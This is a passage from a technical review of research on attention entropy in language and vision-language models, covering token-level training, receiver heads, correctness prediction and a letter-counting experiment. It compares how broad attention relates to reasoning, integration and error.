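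Training on anchors was stable but gave slightly worse results than training on everything. Training on explorers failed in five of eight runs. In the failed runs, some models began to write very short responses, some wrote responses of erratic length, and others gradually reasoned less well. The other three runs reached 12.31% on AIME, more than twice the accuracy of training on everything. Li and colleagues conclude that explorers contain a useful signal for hard problems, but a model can rarely learn from them alone.

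They then tried to use that signal without the instability by weighting training towards tokens with low entropy at first and shifting towards those with high entropy over 80 steps. With entropy from layer 20, this raised the average from 34.39% to 37.15%, and the worst of its three runs beat the best of three ordinary ones. Entropy from layer 8 gave the highest average, 37.40%. The method also raised the average in two other models, from 37.49% to 41.06% in Qwen3-14B and from 30.82% to 34.47% in Qwen2.5-7B. Attention entropy therefore seems to identify something that matters for training.

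### Position, uncertainty and step size

If explorers tended to come early or late in a response, their position, rather than their broad attention, could explain the results. Li and colleagues tested this by training on only the first or last 20% of each response. Accuracy stayed near zero with the first 20%, while training on the last 20% improved it somewhat but left it well below the level reached with full training. Neither version behaved like training on anchors or explorers, so entropy is not simply a proxy for position.

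These controls do not rule out subtler effects of position, because explorers could be scattered throughout a response and still cluster at the starts of sentences or formulas. A stricter control would use random tokens with the same positions and types as the explorers. The paper describes matched controls of this kind but gives no results for them.

Uncertainty about the next token does not explain the results either. Training on the 20% of tokens that the model found hardest to predict gave an average of 34.35%, almost the same as full training, but only 1.84% on AIME. Surviving explorer runs, by contrast, made their largest gain on AIME.

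The size of the updates could also have caused the collapses. When a model learns from a fifth of the tokens and averages over only those, each token has about five times its usual influence. Averaging over the whole response removes this increase, but explorer training then became too weak and still often ended in very short responses. Anchor training worked with either method. The direction of the updates may explain this difference. Explorer updates were often large but, for part of the training, aligned poorly with the updates from all tokens.

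### What the training results leave open

The 12.31% average on AIME covers only three explorer runs, selected because they had not collapsed. All eight runs averaged 4.62%, below full training, and the two averages imply that the five failed runs solved essentially no AIME problems. The AIME set has 30 problems, so the surviving runs solved about two more than full training did. They also did better than full training on olympiad problems but slightly worse on the other two sets.

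Training on a random 20% of tokens also raised AIME accuracy, to 8.12%. This gain was about a third as large as the surviving runs' gain, and it cannot have come from selecting tokens with broad attention.

The weighted training has a similar problem. Reversing the schedule to favour high-entropy tokens first and low-entropy tokens later gave an average of 36.85%, close to the original 37.15%. The reversed version did much worse on AIME (3.78%, against 9.75%) but better on the other three sets combined. Most of the average gain therefore does not depend on learning from anchors before explorers. Li and colleagues also did not test assigning the same changing weights to tokens at random, which would have shown how much of the gain depends on entropy.

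Even a secure training result would leave open the main question of how the model computed a token. Training on a token changes how likely the model is to write it in that context, which can be useful wherever a response could go right or wrong, whether the model combined five earlier results to produce the token or copied one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the causal relevance of broad attention only indirectly. A direct test would change the earlier results that an explorer attends to and check whether the model still writes the same token.

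Because they averaged the heads before computing entropy, an explorer may also be a token on which narrow heads disagree.

The words give mixed support to the idea that explorers combine results. Li and colleagues divided tokens at the median entropy of each response and listed the common words in each half. The broad half contains "divide" and "minus", which plausibly involve combining quantities. It also contains "frac", "left" and "begin", which are commands in LaTeX, the typesetting language for mathematics. The command "begin" does not combine anything itself, though the model may already be preparing a formula when it writes it. The narrow half contains "so", "because", "then" and "wait", although these words often mark a conclusion or a change of plan.

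### Heads that narrow onto particular sentences

*Thought Anchors* examines reasoning sentence by sentence. Its "anchors" are influential sentences, not the anchor tokens described above. The study used DeepSeek's reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 20 responses to difficult maths problems. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

For each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, the researchers calculated how much attention each sentence received from later sentences, excluding the nearest ones. Some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, directed far more attention to a few sentences than to the rest, and tended to do so across problems. These sentences were mostly plans, expressions of doubt and checks of earlier work, while calculations received little attention.

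Sentences that received more attention from these heads tended to have more influence on the later reasoning. To measure influence, the researchers had the model continue its response 100 times from just before a sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compared the results. The correlation with attention was positive in 18 of 20 responses but averaged only 0.22, so attention from receiver heads is a weak guide to which sentences influence the later reasoning.

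One response shows how narrow attention could support a comparison. The problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies the five digits by four to get 20. It then converts the number to decimal (419,430) and calculates that this needs only 19 binary digits. After identifying the conflict, it checks its arithmetic and suggests that the first method wrongly counted a leading zero.

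The researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the model's predictions for each later sentence changed. The effects were largest for a few pairs of sentences. Blocking sentence 12, which casts doubt on the model's answer of 20, affected sentence 43, which gives the answer of 19, and sentence 66, which contains a suggested explanation for the discrepancy. Blocking sentence 43 affected sentence 65, a question about why the answers differ.

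By that point, the model has compressed dozens of tokens of working into two written numbers. It can compare the methods by looking up those numbers, without attending to every step that produced them. Written reasoning may therefore need narrower attention than the amount of information in the problem suggests. This is only one example, though, and sentences outside the peaks may still have had an effect. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

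### Comparing and removing the heads

The researchers gave the same responses to Qwen-14B, the base model without the extra training in reasoning. The top receiver heads in the reasoning model gave the most-attended sentences 1.8 times as much attention as the corresponding heads in the base model did. This suggests that learning to reason made some heads attend more narrowly.

The result did not replicate in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. That model also has receiver heads, but *Thought Anchors* found no difference between it and its base model, and therefore calls the conclusion "somewhat tenuous". Even for the Qwen pair, the base model was given responses written by another model, which might have affected how it distributed its attention.

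Removing heads provides more direct evidence that they matter. On 32 maths problems, the intact reasoning model was right 64.1% of the time. The researchers removed either receiver heads or the same number of other heads from the same layers:

| Heads removed | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. Removing 512 receiver heads lowered the model's score by 36 percentage points, significantly more than the 27 points lost by removing 512 other heads, so receiver heads were more important on average. But the model evidently needs many of the other heads too, which do not single out particular sentences. Since 512 heads are more than a quarter of the total, removing them may also have damaged abilities other than reasoning.

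### How position shapes received attention

A sentence can receive more attention because of where it appears, regardless of its content. Suppose each sentence in a 144-sentence response spreads its attention evenly over all the earlier ones. Sentence 24 divides its attention among 23 sentences, and sentence 144 among 143. Under the scoring method in *Thought Anchors*, sentence 20 would receive an average of 0.015 and sentence 100 an average of 0.008. The earlier sentence scores almost twice as high even though no head attends to it selectively.

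Real attention also gives more weight to recent text, which raises the scores of later sentences and partly offsets this effect. The researchers acknowledge both influences. They found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated the results, but they corrected for it only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

The 16 strongest receiver heads tended to give more attention to the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60, which suggests that some common factor influences them. The correlation was 0.45 for randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement isn't specific to receiver heads. Sentence position is one likely cause, but it is less likely to explain the 1.8-fold difference between the Qwen models, since both were given the same sentences in the same order.

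Shuffling the sentences of a finished response would help show whether attention heads respond to position or content. The peaks of attention would stay in the same places if the heads respond to position, and move with the sentences if they respond to content. However, shuffling would also make the reasoning incoherent, which could itself change the attention.

### Attributing one step to earlier steps

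The influence of each reasoning step can be measured without relying on attention weights. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) introduces AttriCoT, which removes one step at a time and runs the model on the remaining text. The removed step's influence on a later step is the drop in the later step's average log-probability per token. One run per removed step is enough to score its influence on everything that follows.

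Wei and colleagues report that, on a set of school maths problems, these scores matched the model's behaviour up to 30% better than scores from the attention-blocking method in *Thought Anchors*. As with other removal scores, a broad map would mean that many earlier steps had an effect.

Like other methods that remove one item at a time, AttriCoT can miss joint effects. If a model calculates a number twice and uses both results, each calculation may still score close to zero.

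### Attention entropy and shorter reasoning

The four model variants that Ma and colleagues compared offer a test of their view that diffuse attention requires longer reasoning. They began with two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers fairly directly and one that reasons at length. They then split the difference between the two models' weights into two parts. One lies along directions that the direct model's weight matrices already use, and the other lies outside them, in what the paper calls the null space. Adding neither part, one part or both to the direct model gives the four variants:

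| Added to the direct model | Attention entropy (nats) | Average response (tokens) | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.873 | 8,280 | 54.1% |
| The part within existing directions | 0.886 | 8,891 | 58.6% |
| The null-space part | 0.861 | 15,071 | 70.2% |
| Both parts (the full reasoning model) | 0.878 | 20,269 | 70.3% |

The null-space variant was as accurate as the full reasoning model, but it used 26% fewer tokens and had 2% lower attention entropy. This is consistent with the view of Ma and colleagues.

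The other two variants do not fit this view. The variant with the highest entropy wrote less than half as much as the full reasoning model, although the paper's text describes its reasoning as the longest. The direct model had higher entropy than the null-space variant but wrote only about half as much. Across all four, the rank correlation between entropy and length is zero. Adding a set of weights also changes much more than attention, so even comparing the two most accurate variants does not show that narrower attention shortened the reasoning.

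### Attention entropy and reasoning features

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang and colleagues looked for internal signals that accompany reasoning. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into separate features. They chose the features that were more active when the model reasoned step by step than when it answered directly. They then compared the activity of these features with attention entropy across layers.

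Attention entropy had correlations of −0.51 to −0.54 in three Qwen3 models and 0.02 in LLaMA3-8B. Zhang and colleagues, who were looking for the best indicator of reasoning, describe it as weak and unstable compared with the length of the internal vectors, which had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. But the negative correlation in the Qwen3 models is moderate and consistent, which counts against the idea that broad attention accompanies reasoning.

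Depth may account for much of this negative correlation. In these models, reasoning features are most active in roughly the last quarter of the layers, so anything that tends to decrease in late layers will correlate negatively with their activity. Comparing layers also cannot show whether attention narrows when a model combines two results.

The choice of layer may change the sign of a correlation. In the last quarter of layers, Zhang and colleagues found positive correlations of 0.23 to 0.37 between attention entropy and uncertainty about the next token. The correlation Li and colleagues found in a middle layer was negative.

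### How broad and narrow attention can coexist

Li and colleagues measured how widely each token spreads its attention, while *Thought Anchors* measures how unevenly sentences receive attention from later text, so the same head can be broad by one measure and narrow by the other.

Suppose a head can attend to 100 earlier sentences, each a single token long. Every later token puts 0.30 of its attention weight on the same important sentence and divides the other 0.70 evenly among the remaining 99. The effective number of sentences is 46, so the attention is broad. But the important sentence receives 42 times as much attention as any other, which would make this a strong receiver head.

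Suppose each later token puts all its weight on one sentence, but a different one each time. The effective number is 1 for every token, so the attention is as narrow as possible. But over the whole response, all the sentences receive the same amount of attention, so the head would not count as a receiver head.

Averaging the heads in a layer, as Li and colleagues did, can also hide receiver heads, since each is only one of 40 heads in its layer in the model that *Thought Anchors* examines.

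Different tokens may also need different kinds of attention. Explorers make up a fifth of each response by definition, so a model could draw on many earlier tokens at those points and only a few elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning features in a late layer of Qwen3-8B were especially active on words such as "but", "so", "thus" and "if". Li and colleagues also list "so" among the narrow-attention words for the base version of that model. Some words that direct an argument may therefore need only a few earlier tokens, while words such as "minus" draw on more.

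Lists of common words are weak evidence for such a division, because the same word can serve different purposes in different places. A better test would compare tokens that depend on two earlier results with tokens at similar positions in a response that depend on only one. If attention were equally broad for both, its breadth would not help identify the tokens that combine results.

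## Broad attention as a sign of difficulty or error

A broad attention map may also mean that no token clearly matched a head's query, so the model has not located the relevant information. If this is the usual cause, attention should be broader when inputs are confusing or the model answers wrongly, and narrowing it should improve the answers. The evidence is mixed, and much of it comes from vision-language models, which answer questions about images.

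### Cluttered images

A vision-language model turns patches of an image into tokens, so researchers can lay its attention map over the picture. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* measures an image's clutter by the share of its pixels that lie on edges and the variety of its colours. Average attention entropy rose steadily with both measures. The paper calls these relationships strong but gives no correlation coefficients, and its graphs plot averages for groups of images, which hide the variation within each group.

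On simple images, attention covered the whole picture in early layers and narrowed to the relevant part in later ones. On cluttered images, such as rows of colourful bottles, it stayed spread out even in late layers. This is consistent with an unfinished search, but clutter also gives the model more to compare, since finding the right bottle among twenty means checking more objects than finding the only bottle in the picture.

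The 11-point fall in accuracy described earlier accompanied a rise in mean entropy from 5.1 to 6.8 nats, equivalent to an increase from about 160 to 900 evenly weighted image tokens. The strong negative correlation that the paper describes holds only for the group averages. If accuracy fell linearly with entropy and the questions were spread evenly over the range, the correlation between entropy and correctness for individual questions would be only about −0.07. Even in the group with the broadest attention, about two-thirds of the answers were correct.

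### Refocusing attention by contrast

The paper also introduces CARVE, a method for finding the parts of an image that matter to a question. It runs the model once with the question and once with the instruction "Write a general description of the image." It then divides one attention map by the other:

$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i^{\text{question}}}{a_i^{\text{general}} + \lambda}$$

The constant $\lambda$ prevents division by very small numbers. Suppose a bright poster gets a weight of 0.04 in both runs, while a small street sign gets 0.03 with the question and 0.01 with the general instruction. The poster has the higher weight in the question map, but its contrast score, ignoring $\lambda$, is 1, while the sign's is 3. CARVE blanks out the low-scoring parts of the image, crops and enlarges the rest, and runs the question again.

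The table gives the accuracy of four models on V\*, which has 191 questions about small targets in cluttered scenes, and on TextVQA, which has questions about text in photographs.

| Model | V\* | V\* with CARVE | TextVQA | TextVQA with CARVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.3% | 57.1% | 72.8% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.8% | 59.7% | 75.0% | 81.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 38.7% | 66.5% | 47.8% | 58.2% |
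| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 42.4% | 74.3% | 57.1% | 61.2% |

Gains were smaller, at most 3.7 percentage points, on science questions that depend more on knowledge.

These results show that it helps to remove irrelevant parts of an image and enlarge the rest. They are weaker evidence that broad attention caused the original errors, because CARVE changes the image, and a larger sign is easier to read however the model attends to it. A more direct test changed the attention weights but not the image. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this raised accuracy on 500 TextVQA questions from 75.0% to 77.1%, compared with 82.0% for the full method.

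CARVE treats the general map as visual noise. That map was close to even, with an effective number of about 86% of all image tokens, compared with 44% for a specific question. But describing a whole image requires information from all over it, so the task may explain the broad attention. The paper also gives an example in which the model needed the background to judge which of two points was closer to the camera. CARVE kept both points but removed the ground between them, and the model answered incorrectly.

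### Predicting wrong answers from attention entropy

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, use the breadth of attention to predict whether a language model's answer is right. Their method, HeadEntropy, gives each head the score

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2$$

and averages it over a stretch of text. The score is 0.06 for weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.75 for four equal weights. It also measures how far the weights would move if the underlying attention scores changed slightly. Ostmeier and colleagues reason that training settles the heads that carry well-learned associations. Attention that would still move easily therefore suggests that the answer rests on something the model has not learned well.

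They tested this idea on five training checkpoints of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using 1,000 trivia questions. The score fell further on questions whose answers had become much more likely since the previous checkpoint than on typical questions. But the pooled change was only 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the score showed no corresponding rise on questions with the least favourable change in answer likelihood.

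The average score over all heads predicted right answers with an AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five sets of questions. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. None of the six other untrained methods did as well on average. But the AUROC varied greatly between models. It was 0.80 to 0.82 for three Qwen3 models, 0.733 for Gemma-4-12B, and only 0.536 for Llama-3.1-8B.

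Length may explain some of this difference. The Qwen3 and Gemma models reason in writing before they answer, and the Llama model does not. If a model writes more on harder questions, its attention will be spread over more tokens by the time it answers. Ostmeier and colleagues did not compare their method with response length.

The untrained method averages the breadth of attention over heads and treats a higher average as a sign of a greater chance of error. A trained version gives each head its own coefficient, which can be positive or negative. Its AUROC was 0.867 on the kind of question it was trained on, but on other kinds it did no better than the simple average. The informative heads therefore seem to differ between tasks. The direction of the relationship between broad attention and error may also vary by head, since a plot for OLMo-2-1B shows some heads contributing positively to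 the trained classifier and others negatively. The paper does not report how many heads go against the assumed direction. A count would be hard to interpret, because heads are correlated and the sign of one coefficient depends on which other heads are in the classifier.

### Harder problems in six models

*Convergence Without Understanding* measures a problem's difficulty by how many of 14 language models solve it. It used 200 problems from benchmarks in maths, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. In each of six models, attention entropy tended to be higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48, so difficulty accounts statistically for about a fifth of the variation in entropy. The paper did not normalise entropy for length, so if the harder prompts were also longer, length could have produced part of the correlation.

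The paper proposes that when a model cannot solve a problem, its attention heads average the text almost evenly, in a way that depends little on what the model has learned. If so, different models should have more similar internal vectors on hard problems than on easy ones. Overall, they did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity was 0.90 for the hardest problems and 0.83 for the easiest.

Maths problems showed the reverse, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, which makes successful models alike, but they acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result. The exception matters because multi-step maths requires integration, yet the proposed effect of diffuse attention is missing there. The researchers did not manipulate attention to test the mechanism, and they describe the evidence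 as correlational.

### Even attribution scores and hallucination

Some researchers interpret broad saliency maps in the same way. In *DioR*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use attribution to decide when a language model should look up documents before it answers. They score each token of the question with integrated gradients and compute the entropy of the scores. They assume that a model will depend on a few key words if it can answer, and on all the words about equally if it is about to hallucinate.

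Guo and colleagues' proof of this assumption derives only the standard result that entropy is highest for an even distribution and lowest for a concentrated one. They label the even distribution "hallucination" and the concentrated one "non-hallucination" without deriving either label from any property of language models. Their direct empirical support is one example of each kind and a graph of attribution entropy for right and wrong answers from Llama 2 7B. They describe the difference in the graph as "subtle".

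Removing the detector that uses these scores slightly lowered the system's accuracy on three sets of about 1,000 questions, from 26.6% to 25.8%, 27.4% to 26.6% and 20.1% to 19.1%. This does not show that evenly spread attribution is a sign of hallucination, because the detector is a small trained network that could have learned any pattern in the scores, including the opposite of the one assumed. The published training procedure also lists the question, the model's answer and the reference answer among its inputs.

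The assumption is most plausible for questions like one of the paper's examples, "Where is the capital of America?", whose answer depends mainly on two words. If a question sets several conditions, a model that answers it properly should depend on all of them, so its attribution scores should be more even.

### Focused attention and reliable answers

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term "Attention–Confidence Assumption" for the idea that the structure of attention indicates how likely an answer is to be right. This is a stronger claim than saying that attention contributes to the answer. The paper tests the assumption on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B and finds that attention structure barely predicts correctness.

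In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), Mann, Xia and colleagues studied the same three families of models with more than 50,000 samples. They measured how many clusters each attention map had, how evenly it covered the image and how its entropy changed between layers. The correlation between these measures and correctness was about 0.001. Agreement among repeated answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.429 with correctness, and when all the answers agreed, more than 90% were right. Attention was still necessary for the models' performance. A head can therefore supply information that an answer needs even if its map doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct.

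Some other results in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* are less clear-cut. Among the heads with the largest effect on the output, attention explained up to 8% of the variation in correctness (a correlation of up to 0.28). A classifier trained on 11 features of attention was right only 52% to 55% of the time, but a more elaborate classifier trained for a particular architecture reached an AUROC of 0.725. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* reports the same figure, so the two papers may not be independent evidence.

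That 0.725 is close to the 0.736 that Ostmeier and colleagues present as a success. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ and only the classifier that scored 0.725 needed training. Still, the two sides disagree more about how to describe a modest signal than about the numbers. Neither figure would justify trusting or rejecting a single answer based on its attention map.

A correlation near zero can also result from pooling tasks in which broad attention has opposite effects. The tasks that Mann and colleagues used included checking whether an object was present and counting objects. Broad attention might help a model count the apples in a picture but hinder it when it only has to find a dog.

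### Attention to the correct option

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) studied where attention went rather than how broad it was. Their benchmark has eight kinds of visual puzzle, including mental rotation and paper folding. People solved about 80% of the puzzles, while the best models solved fewer than half. On 200 puzzles, the researchers measured how much attention the model gave to the correct option while it reasoned.

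This amount correlated with correctness at 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for background tokens that attract attention regardless of the question. It therefore accounts for 12% to 17% of the variation. When the model was right, the correct option scored 0.24 and the wrong options 0.16. When it was wrong, the scores were almost equal, at 0.18 and 0.17.

When the model answered wrongly, the option it chose and the correct one received about the same attention in the corrected scores. If having already chosen an option were the whole reason a model attends more to it, the chosen option should have received more. The result gives some support to the view that evenly spread attention reflects a failure to select. The model may still have compared the options, since an inconclusive comparison could produce the same attention map.

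Even among the quarter of puzzles with the most attention on the correct option, the models' accuracy remained well below that of people. Sinha and colleagues conclude that models can often locate the relevant part of an image without being able to reason reliably about it.

### Interference between similar words

Psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language, suggests a more specific reason why attention might spread. In one family of theories, a reader who reaches a verb uses cues such as "singular noun" to retrieve its subject from memory. Other words that match the cues compete with the subject, an effect called similarity-based interference. In *Accounting for Agreement Phenomena in Sentence Comprehension with Transformer Language Models* (2021), Ryu and Lewis found that GPT-2's attention was more diffuse when a sentence contained a similar but irrelevant noun, as these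 theories would predict.

The softmax formula shows how this could happen. Consider a hypothetical head that attends to singular nouns when the model reaches the verb in "The key to the cabinets was rusty". It scores "key" at 5, "cabinets" at 2 and the other three words before the verb at 0. The weight on "key" is 0.93, and the effective number of tokens is 1.4. Replacing "cabinets" with "cabinet", which is singular and scores 4, lowers the weight on "key" to 0.72 and raises the effective number to 1.9. Both sentences have the same length, so dilution by length cannot explain the change. The verb's number depends only on "key" in both, so the broader attention is not integration.

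Interference is especially hard to rule out when a model must compare things. A question about which of two rivers is longer requires two similar facts, which are easy to confuse. An attention head that gives each river half its attention weight may be supplying both lengths for a later comparison, or it may have failed to single out the one river that matched its query.

One way to separate these possibilities is to increase the demands on a model without changing the facts it needs. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, inserted sums between the words of a sentence, told the model either to ignore or to solve them, and then asked about the sentence. When GPT-4o had to solve the sums, it became less accurate on implausible sentences, such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", in four of the six grammatical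 constructions tested. They did not measure attention. Measuring its entropy under both instructions, in a model with accessible weights, would help show whether extra load broadens attention when the relevant facts stay the same.

### More facts and more confusion

Both readings predict broader attention on hard questions, because these often require more facts and also cause more confusion. The invented figures below illustrate how easy it is to mistake one explanation for the other. They cover 100 easy questions, most of which need one fact, and 100 hard questions, most of which need three. The last two columns give the effective number of tokens under two assumptions about what broadens attention.

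| Level | Facts needed | Questions | Wrong answers | Tokens if breadth follows difficulty | Tokens if breadth follows facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 1 | 80 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Easy | 3 | 20 | 10% | 10 | 30 |
| Hard | 1 | 20 | 40% | 30 | 10 |
| Hard | 3 | 80 | 40% | 30 | 30 |

If breadth follows difficulty, the number of facts a question needs makes no difference to breadth within each level of difficulty. Across all the questions, though, the average effective number is 14 for those that need one fact and 26 for those that need three, and the correlation between facts and breadth is 0.6. A researcher who pooled the questions might therefore mistakenly conclude that attention broadens to gather more facts.

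Difficulty has no effect on the breadth of attention once the number of facts a question needs is fixed. This is consistent with attention spreading only when a question needs more facts. The error rates alone could suggest that broad attention is a sign of confusion, because 34% of the answers with broad maps are wrong, compared with 16% of those with narrow maps.

Breadth can still be informative when it only tracks how hard a question is. A broad map then raises the probability from 50% to 80% that a question needs three facts, because most hard questions do. But if the researcher already knows that the question is hard, the map adds no further evidence that it needs three facts.

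The results of Ostmeier and colleagues for separate sets of questions help a little, because the number of facts probably varies less within some sets than across all of them:

| Question set | Task | AUROC of untrained HeadEntropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | Checking claims against evidence | 0.632 |
| HotpotQA | Combining information from several passages | 0.668 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 0.693 |
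| MedMCQA | Medical multiple choice | 0.806 |
| MATH | Mathematical problems | 0.879 |

Even on HotpotQA, whose questions are meant to require information from more than one passage, broader attention was modestly associated with wrong answers. Differences in the number of facts a question requires are therefore unlikely to explain the whole association. The association was strongest for mathematical problems, which can vary widely in difficulty, number of steps and length of solution, and any of these could broaden attention.

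Adjusting statistically for difficulty may hide a real effect of the number of required facts on attention. If researchers define difficulty by how many models fail, some questions will count as hard because they need three facts. An equally hard question that needs only one fact must be hard for another reason, such as an obscure fact or a distracting passage, and that reason may also broaden attention. Experiments that hold difficulty fixed therefore also need to control what makes each question hard.

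## Even use of evidence with uneven attention: a letter-counting experiment

In a counting task, researchers know exactly how much each piece of evidence should affect the answer. They can measure how much it did and compare this with the attention map for the same answer. Xue, Wilson and Xiong did this with letters in *Counting on Thinking*. After the models reasoned in writing, their answers depended almost equally on all 40 letters, but attention from the final step was still concentrated on the first and last.

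### The task

The model receives one letter per conversation turn and must identify at the end which of two target letters appeared more often. The standard version has 40 letters, 22 of one target and 18 of the other. Xue and colleagues also used sequences of 20 and 60 letters, larger and smaller differences between the target counts, and sequences in which about a fifth of the letters were distractors. They gave each of seven models about 200 sequences per version. The models were fairly small, with at most 12 billion parameters used per token.

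At every turn but the last, the researchers filled in the model's reply as "WAIT". After the last letter they split each trial in two. In one branch the model answered directly, and in the other it first wrote out its reasoning ("thinking"). Both branches had the same history, so any difference between them arose after the last letter. (The three Qwen models also used different sampling settings in the two modes.)

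Broad attention would suit this task perfectly, as it did the earlier majority vote.

### Integration kernels

To find out how much each position affected the answer, Xue and colleagues coded each letter as a number: $x_i = +1$ for one target (call it A), $-1$ for the other (B) and 0 for a distractor. They took $y$, the model's final score for A minus its score for B, and fitted a regression across trials:

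$$y = b + \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $T$ is the number of letters, $b$ is any constant preference for A, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The weight $w_i$ measures how far a letter at position $i$ moves the answer towards that letter. Together, the weights form the integration kernel. Correct counting weights every position equally, so the kernel should be flat.

An invented model sees four letters, three As and one B. The table shows its score difference for each position of the B, alongside the scores of a model that counts correctly.

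| Sequence | Model that favours recent letters | Model that counts evenly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B A A A | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| A B A A | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| A A B A | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| A A A B | −0.4 | 0.9 |

The first model's scores fit weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.1, which is a recency effect. In the last sequence, the first three letters contribute 0.7 in favour of A and the final letter contributes 1.1 in favour of B, so the model wrongly chooses B. The even counter has a weight of 0.45 at every position, so moving the B does not change its score. The first model still gets three of the four sequences right, so you could not tell from its accuracy alone which letters it underweights.

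An integration kernel has an advantage over a saliency map of a single finished text. The model writes new reasoning for each sequence, so the kernel includes any influence a letter has through that reasoning. But the kernel does not show how the influence arises, so a recency effect could mean that the model ignored the early letters, or that it encoded them and later lost the information.

The method comes from research on human and animal decisions. Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020), in *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, had 133 people listen to 20 clicks and say which ear had received more. Only 16 people weighted the clicks about evenly (a flat kernel), while 71 gave most weight to the middle of the sequence, 41 to the early clicks and 5 to the late ones. Xue and colleagues describe this kind of integration as automatic in humans, but it is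 evidently often uneven. They did not test people on the letter task.

### How thinking changed the use of evidence

Xue and colleagues scored performance by the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. A 50:50 guess scores 0.693. Direct answers averaged close to this, and slightly worse in all but the two versions with the largest differences relative to sequence length. A model can score worse than a 50:50 guess even if most of its answers are right, because the measure heavily penalises confident mistakes. For example, a model that is right on 60% of trials but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 90% scores 0.98.

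Direct answers also got worse as sequences grew from 20 to 60 letters, even though the gap between the two targets grew from two letters to six. The kernels for direct answers had a small peak at the start, little weight through most of the sequence, and a steep rise at the end.

Thinking improved the score at every length and every difference between the targets, and made the kernel nearly flat. The weights were also larger overall, partly because the scores were more decisive, so the shape of the kernel is the better comparison.

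A flat kernel does not prove integration by itself. Stine, Zylberberg and colleagues (2020) showed in *Differentiating between integration and non-integration strategies in perceptual decision making* that a decision-maker who uses only one randomly timed sample per trial can also produce a flat kernel, because over many trials every moment is used equally often.

Accuracy helps to distinguish integrating several samples from relying on one. Hyafil, de la Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal integration is a robust feature of perceptual decisions*, studied tasks in which the experimenter controls each sample, and one of their two monkeys performed better than any single-sample strategy allowed. In the letter task, a random letter from the standard sequence matches the correct answer only 55% of the time. Relying on that letter alone could lower the negative log-likelihood from 0.693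 to 0.688 at best, so any sizeable improvement requires using more than one letter.

### Attention from the final answer

Xue and colleagues measured attention at the point where the model gives its answer, in four of the seven models. They recorded five layers of each model and used separate trials to choose the smallest set of heads that supplied at least 90% of the attention to the letters. They averaged these heads and rescaled the result so that the letters' shares summed to 1.

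For direct answers, attention had a weak peak at the first letter and a strong one at the last, much like the kernel. The first peak may partly reflect the general tendency to use early tokens as attention sinks. When the model answered after thinking, the same heads still attended mainly to the two ends at all three sequence lengths. Averaging heads can only broaden a map, so it did not cause this concentration.

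The answer after thinking therefore depended on letters in the middle of the sequence that these heads barely attended to at the last step. The answer token integrated 40 items without the broad attention that Li and colleagues used to identify explorer tokens.

Final-step attention was concentrated on the ends whether or not the model used the evidence evenly, so the shape of the attention map barely helped distinguish the two cases. The experiment had no condition in which final-step attention to the letters was broad. It shows that the model can integrate evidence without broad attention at the last step, but it cannot show how often broad attention accompanies integration.

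The rescaling hides how much attention the letters received in total. After thinking, the model may hardly have used the original letters at the last step. If so, how it distributed attention among them would matter little. The selected heads also came from only five layers, so the experiment could have missed broader attention elsewhere.

### Repeated games

In a second experiment, the models played ten games of up to 20 letters in one conversation, answering directly and learning after each game only whether they had been right. Their answers got worse but more confident. The weight on the last letter grew, and so did the newest letter's share of the attention to the current game's letters.

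Normalised attention entropy over the whole conversation fell from 0.630 in the first three games to 0.607 in the last three. By this measure, attention narrowed as performance declined, the opposite of what one would expect if errors came with diffuse attention. But the conversation was also growing. If the context had grown from 1,500 tokens to 5,000, for example, the effective number of tokens attended to would have risen from about 100 to 176, and by that measure attention would have broadened.

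Across all heads in the recorded layers, only about 4% of the final attention went to the current game's letters, which shows how much a rescaled curve can leave out.

### Integration spread over reasoning steps

Xue and colleagues attribute the even kernel to what happens during thinking. In a selected 20-letter trial with a Gemma model, attention moved through the letters in order as the model counted them, then again as it rechecked them. A Qwen model made only one pass. When giving the final answer, both models directed part of their attention to the counts and conclusions they had written.

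Each step of such a count needs only two things, the previous total and the next letter:

$$z_i = z_{i-1} + x_i$$

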